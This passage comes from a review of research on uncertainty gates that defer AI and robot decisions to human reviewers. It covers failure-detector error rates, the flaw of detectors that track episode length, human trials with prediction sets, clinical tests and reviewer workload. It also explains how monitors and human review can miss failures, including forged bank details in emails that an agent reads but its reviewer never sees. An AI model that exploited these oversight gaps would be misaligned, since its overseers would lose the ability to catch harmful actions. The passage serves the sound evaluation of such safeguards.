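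*SAFECAST* (2026) tries to adapt this type of detector to new conditions by changing its training and calibration data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one of the older detectors used for comparison raised an alarm in about 60% of successful real-world runs, even though it used a conformal threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot.

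*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports tests of failure monitors on a physical robot. On a task with a stove, the best monitor missed 3 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. The typical warning came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with cups, the best monitor missed 6 of 14 failures and also raised one false alarm.

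A monitor with the error rates from the stove results could still be a nuisance on a reliable robot. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it would catch about 36 of the failures and raise about 119 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

### Is the detector watching the robot or the clock?

Differences in run length can also inflate a detector's score. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues until time runs out, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed time can separate the two without any information from the robot.

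Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared such a clock with FIPER, a published failure detector, on five tasks. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks. On PushT, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps, the clock scored 97.1% and FIPER 71.2%. FIPER caught 98.3% of the failures there but also raised an alarm in 55.9% of successful runs.

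To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with a different policy and changed only the rule for when an episode ends. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance level, to 96.5%.

A fairer test compares runs that are still going at the same moment. A quarter of the way through the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough runs to measure it. On PushT it was no better than chance at any of the moments tested. However, the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. The SAFE study had already allowed for differences in run length by scoring all runs of a task over the same length of time.

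Li and colleagues also measured how much the camera adds to data on the robot's position and movements. In 1,248 further episodes on two tasks, the camera data raised the chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one by only 0.35 percentage points, less than the 2 points they had set in advance as the smallest useful gain. They conclude that nobody has yet established that these alarms give useful early warning.

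### What laboratory trials can establish

Most robot tests are small. KnowNo's sorting robot made the right plan in 38 of 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 87%. Ren and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot with a target success rate of 85%. It asked for help in nine of ten trials and succeeded in nine, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 56%.

Small calibration sets add to the uncertainty. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set thresholds using 19 successful runs per task and a 5% limit on false alarms. With so few runs, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate then averages 5% across calibration sets, but about one set in seven would give a true rate above 10%. The physical robot tests used 20 successful runs per task and 10 failures of each type.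 Even a detector that made no mistakes in these tests could have a true false-alarm rate of 14% and miss 26% of failures of a given type.

Tests can also provide less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because the same scene tends to produce the same failure. In the test with cups, the monitor caught all six failures on the second cup and none of the four on the first. If there had been ten more failures on the second cup and the monitor had caught them too, its detection rate would have risen from 60% to 80% without any improvement in the monitor.

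Researchers also stage the tasks. For KnowNo, they wrote a list of possible scenes and instructions and drew both the calibration and test tasks from it, which made the tasks exchangeable by design. They avoided putting toys together that the camera software confused, and stuck tape on the donuts and waffles so that the suction gripper could hold them. These are reasonable ways to test a planner, but a household has no such list, and its owner won't prepare objects for the robot. For SAFE, researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real task, which helps to measure failure detection but doesn't show how often a robot in use would fail.

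Most tests of failure detectors score recorded runs, in which the alarm did not stop the robot. A stop may come too late, or leave the robot holding a pan over a hot stove. Measuring the benefit of stopping would take a controlled trial that lets the alarm interrupt only some runs and counts the delays and mistakes of whoever responds.

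## Studies with people and evidence from real use

In the earlier table of 1,000 expenses, the assistant misfiled 60 of the 400 it handled alone, and the gate deferred the other 600. If the bookkeeper misfiles 5% of the deferred expenses, the company has 90 errors in total. At 20% it has 180, two thirds of them from deferred expenses. Deferring reduces errors only if whoever receives the case handles it better than the assistant would have. The same applies to an automatic fallback. In simulations, the robot that Gaus and colleagues studied had more collisions when it drove straight ahead after deferring than when it waited.

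Most experiments with people test whether a prediction set helps someone choose the right label for a picture or text. This matters for a gate because the set is an obvious thing to give the person who receives a deferred case.

### Prediction sets as help

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a highlighted phrase referred to. In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, between 92% and 98% depending on the task, and participants knew the figure.

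People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three answers or given no help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown three answers. Part of the benefit probably came from having fewer wrong answers to consider, since the conformal sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average. Another 50 people did the emotion task with conformal sets averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and they were right 56.9% of the time. Conformal sets clearly saved time on the phrase task, but people without help were fastest on the emotion task.

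Conformal sets helped people most when the sets contained a single answer. If a system acts alone in those cases, people see only the cases where the sets help less. Those cases are also harder for people, as even participants without help did worse when the model's sets were large.

The person may also be less accurate than the model. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people with conformal sets. The model also beat people with the sets on the phrase task, but on the object task even people without help beat the model. These averages cover all cases, so they don't show who would do better on the deferred ones. A company would have to compare its bookkeeper with its AI assistant on those cases before assuming that asking the bookkeeper is safer.

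### Unfamiliar images

Cresswell and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same kind of data. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, also tested on photographs they distorted with heavy blur, frost or snow. Each of 599 participants labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them distorted, by choosing from 1,000 categories. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidences, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target.

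Participants were right about 41% of the time without predictions and 63% to 66% of the time with them. The type of display made little difference overall but a large one for some photographs. On undistorted photographs that were hard for the model, people were right 74.2% of the time with sets averaging eight labels and 52.8% of the time with sets averaging about 51. On distorted photographs that were still easy for the model, people were right less often with sets than with the top answer alone (79.5% against 89.6%).

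The table shows accuracy on distorted photographs that the model found hard.

| Average set size | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, the sets nearly doubled accuracy. In the second, they made no real difference, and the top ten answers lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. That list contained the right label for only two of the ten photographs in the group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions for photographs like these. A gate could do this by sending the person the case without the model's suggestions whenever the set is very large.

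The sets did relatively well here because they still contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs in each row. The coverage theorem doesn't apply to distorted photographs, and coverage was about 80% on other selections of them. The study did not test how people cope when coverage falls much further. Participants took about 20 minutes on average, and slightly longer if they saw ten answers or a set.

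### Limiting people to the set

The participants in both studies could choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better without that freedom. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 images into 16 categories. Participants had to choose from the prediction set in the strict version, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and pick any category.

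The strict version was more accurate at every risk budget in the useful range. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The lenient version depends on people recognising when the set omits the right answer, which the results suggest they often misjudged. The study reports no effect on time and did not test how a change in the data would affect the results.

In the strict version, the coverage at which people answer most accurately may be lower than the company would otherwise choose. Suppose sets with 98% coverage are large, and people pick the right answer from 85% of the sets that contain it, so they are right in 83% of cases. If sets with 94% coverage are small enough that people pick the right answer from 93% of those that contain it, they are right in 87% of cases, even though three times as many sets omit the answer.

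Finding the best setting by testing each one on people would take many responses. The method needs fewer because it assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it, so one response gives information about many settings. In the study, people were usually more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images. But researchers can't test the assumption directly, because the same person can't answer a question for the first time with two different sets.

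A strict system can also cause mistakes that people would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, used conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between preventing such mistakes and improving average accuracy.

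The strict result may not apply to agents, because one of the 16 categories in the image task was always right. A bookkeeper, by contrast, might need to reject every payment on the list or pay a supplier that is not on file. KnowNo, the robot system that asks for help, includes "an option not listed here" among its choices to cover such cases.

### Games, conversations and panels

An agent's actions affect its later decisions, unlike labels given to separate images. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. At each step, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and players could choose only from those that scored close to the best one. Players with this help did about 30% better than unaided players and more than 2% better than the agent alone, which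 itself did much better than unaided players.

These action sets were not conformal and had no coverage guarantee. The researchers instead searched for the cut-off that led to the best results in the game. A company can't easily run such a search with real payments, because the search has to try poor settings too.

Conversations raise a similar problem, since a system's suggestions can change what the person proposes next. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes an online method that aims to keep the right answer in the system's set if the person has already listed it, and to add it if the person has missed it. Users can define both requirements more precisely, for example by protecting only answers the person has listed twice in a row.

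The researchers tested the method in medical conversations simulated with language models and in a study where people solved picture puzzles. The method kept both kinds of failure at the chosen rates, and changing those rates predictably changed people's accuracy. Like other online methods, it needs the right answer after each case.

The limits apply to failures as a share of all cases. If the bookkeeper starts with the right answer in only 20% of cases, the system could drop a quarter of those right answers and still meet a 5% limit.

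A company with an ensemble could show each model's answer to a human reviewer, but *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) offers little evidence that a larger panel would help. It reports tests of panels of AI advisers on three tasks, including predictions about dating and whether offenders would reoffend. Larger panels did not consistently make people rely more on the advice. People became more confident when they received AI advice, but the number of advisers did not explain the increase.

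### What a coverage guarantee tells a person

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction sets with calibrated probabilities. Someone who knows the probability of each outcome and how bad it would be can work out which action has the lowest expected loss. A coverage guarantee does not supply those probabilities, so the best way to use even an accurate prediction set is not fully defined.

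Suppose the prediction set for an invoice contains Meridian Print and Meridian Paper. A phone call to check costs €10 and a wrong payment costs €40. If the chance that it is Meridian Print is 80%, paying Meridian Print without a call has an expected cost of €8, so the bookkeeper should pay. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is €20, so the bookkeeper should call, even though the set is the same.

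People can also easily mistake average coverage for the probability in a single case. In the emotion task run by Cresswell and colleagues, participants read on screen, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed emotions. The researchers warn that the guarantee may not hold among cases with large sets, which are the ones a gate would defer.

Kiyani and colleagues derived a worst-case decision rule from the coverage guarantee. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead proposes a rule that minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with that guarantee, and designs the prediction sets to suit the rule. Software could follow either rule exactly, but someone must assign numerical values to the outcomes, and neither rule predicts what a bookkeeper will do when shown a prediction set.

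Another approach is to design sets for particular kinds of user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert verifier, who recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, and a random guesser, who picks any answer in the set. If every set has four answers and coverage is 90%, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 22.5%. Real users are probably somewhere in between, so a company has to measure how its own staff use the sets.

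The experiments partly answer Hullman and colleagues' objection, because participants often benefited from prediction sets without a formal rule for using them. But the benefit varied with set size and image type, and it would not have been predictable from the coverage guarantee.

### From labelling images to approving actions

Reviewing an agent's actions differs from these experiments. If an agent takes 100 actions per task, the gate defers 10 of them, and the company runs 20 tasks a day, someone has to review 200 actions a day. If 2% of those are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but lets through all four harmful actions.

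Participants in the image studies had to choose a label for every image, so they could not respond with a simple approval. Both Cresswell and Zhang paid them more for right answers, which gave them a reason to be careful. Even so, 48% of the participants who saw prediction sets in Zhang's study never chose a label outside them on the distorted photographs. This shows how strongly a list of suggestions can limit people's answers, although it is not the same as approving requests out of habit.

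Frequent false alarms could make reviewers more likely to approve requests out of habit. The phone-agent system CORA flagged 54% of safe sessions in one test, so a reviewer would often have found nothing wrong. None of the studies with people measured whether reviewers become less careful after weeks of such requests.

Time pressure is also largely untested. Cresswell's participants had no time limit, although their mostly fixed pay gave them a reason to be quick. They saw the right answer after each response, which could teach them when to trust the model, whereas a bookkeeper may wait weeks for such feedback.

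The reviewer may also have less information than the agent. In the image studies, the person and the model looked at the same picture, and the wildfire system was designed for situations where the person may know more than the AI. An agent may have read 30 emails before proposing a payment, while the reviewer sees only the supplier's name and the amount. If one of the emails contained forged bank details, the reviewer may have no way to notice. Showing the reviewer the whole history would fix that, but the extra reading would make it harder to handle 200 requests a day.

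A company could test its reviewers by mixing known harmful proposals into their normal requests, without carrying out any of these proposals that they approve. The share that reviewers stop, measured at different times of day and under different workloads, would show how much protection deferring to them gives.

### Tests on clinical data

Medicine has many past cases with known answers, which makes retrospective tests possible. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles to outline meningiomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. They trained on 1,655 scans from 788 patients and tested on 68 scans from 43 patients. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline, the typical score was 0.93, and it was 0.92 in a further 353 patients.

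The areas that the ensemble marked as uncertain tended to match those that neuroradiologists considered ambiguous, and its ranges for tumour volume were well calibrated. This suggests that the ensemble could direct a doctor's attention to the ambiguous parts of a scan. The study assessed outlines, uncertainty maps and volumes but, like the radiotherapy study by Brodeur and colleagues, did not measure whether doctors made better decisions with the uncertainty estimates.

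*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes TRUECAM, which applies split conformal prediction to the diagnosis of non-small cell lung cancer from digital images of tissue slides. The method turns the model's output into a set of possible diagnoses. If the set contains more than one, a pathologist has to decide, and the coverage guarantee does not limit the pathologist's errors.

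*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method for choosing clinical actions and certifying how often they are harmful. It reports tests on images of COVID-19, skin lesions and retinopathy, an eye disease. The table shows how many severe cases each certificate would need even if the gate made no harmful errors on them.

| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% limit | Needed for 2% limit | Needed for 5% limit |
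|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retinopathy | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

The COVID-19 and skin data were large enough only for the 5% limit, and the retinopathy data were too small for any of the three limits. The prediction sets were also large, averaging 6.2 of the 8 possible skin diagnoses and 4.4 of the 5 retinopathy grades, so a doctor would learn little from reading them. The method uses the sets mainly to choose actions.

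The researchers added the option of referring a patient to a doctor, and assumed that a referral does no harm. Adding this option cut the modelled loss from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the cost of a referral. At the lowest cost, the system referred every patient. In a real clinic, referring everyone could delay treatment for the patients who need it most, and the model leaves out that harm.

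### How much review an office agent needs

In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI and two universities evaluated 16 agent systems on 750 retrospective audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the medical standard, give a verdict and state its confidence. A gate then accepted the verdict or sent it to a clinician.

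The method first finds the gate that reaches a target success rate with the least human review, then tests that gate on separate cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. The most likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its errors.

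A 76% target still allows almost a quarter of the audits to be wrong. The results also depend on a model of human oversight that the user must specify, so they do not show how well busy clinicians would do the reviews. Chatrath and colleagues could test the gate by replaying saved runs because it acts only after an audit is finished.

### Pilots and routine use

These clinical and office tests used existing images or records, so they can show how a gate would have sorted old cases but not what would have happened to the patients. A pilot would apply the gate to a limited number of current cases and follow the outcomes. Routine use would also expose the gate to ordinary workloads, staff changes and software updates.

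No public record of a conformal or ensemble gate in routine use in vehicles, aviation, medicine or enterprise agents appears to include all three of its harm rate, its deferral rate and its reviewers' error rate. No pilot study appears to include all three either. Companies may use such gates without publishing the results.

There appears to be no official guidance in these fields that either method is sufficient grounds for letting a system act without approval. A company that adopts one has to decide for itself how much risk to accept and what evidence is enough, including evidence about the people who handle the deferred cases.
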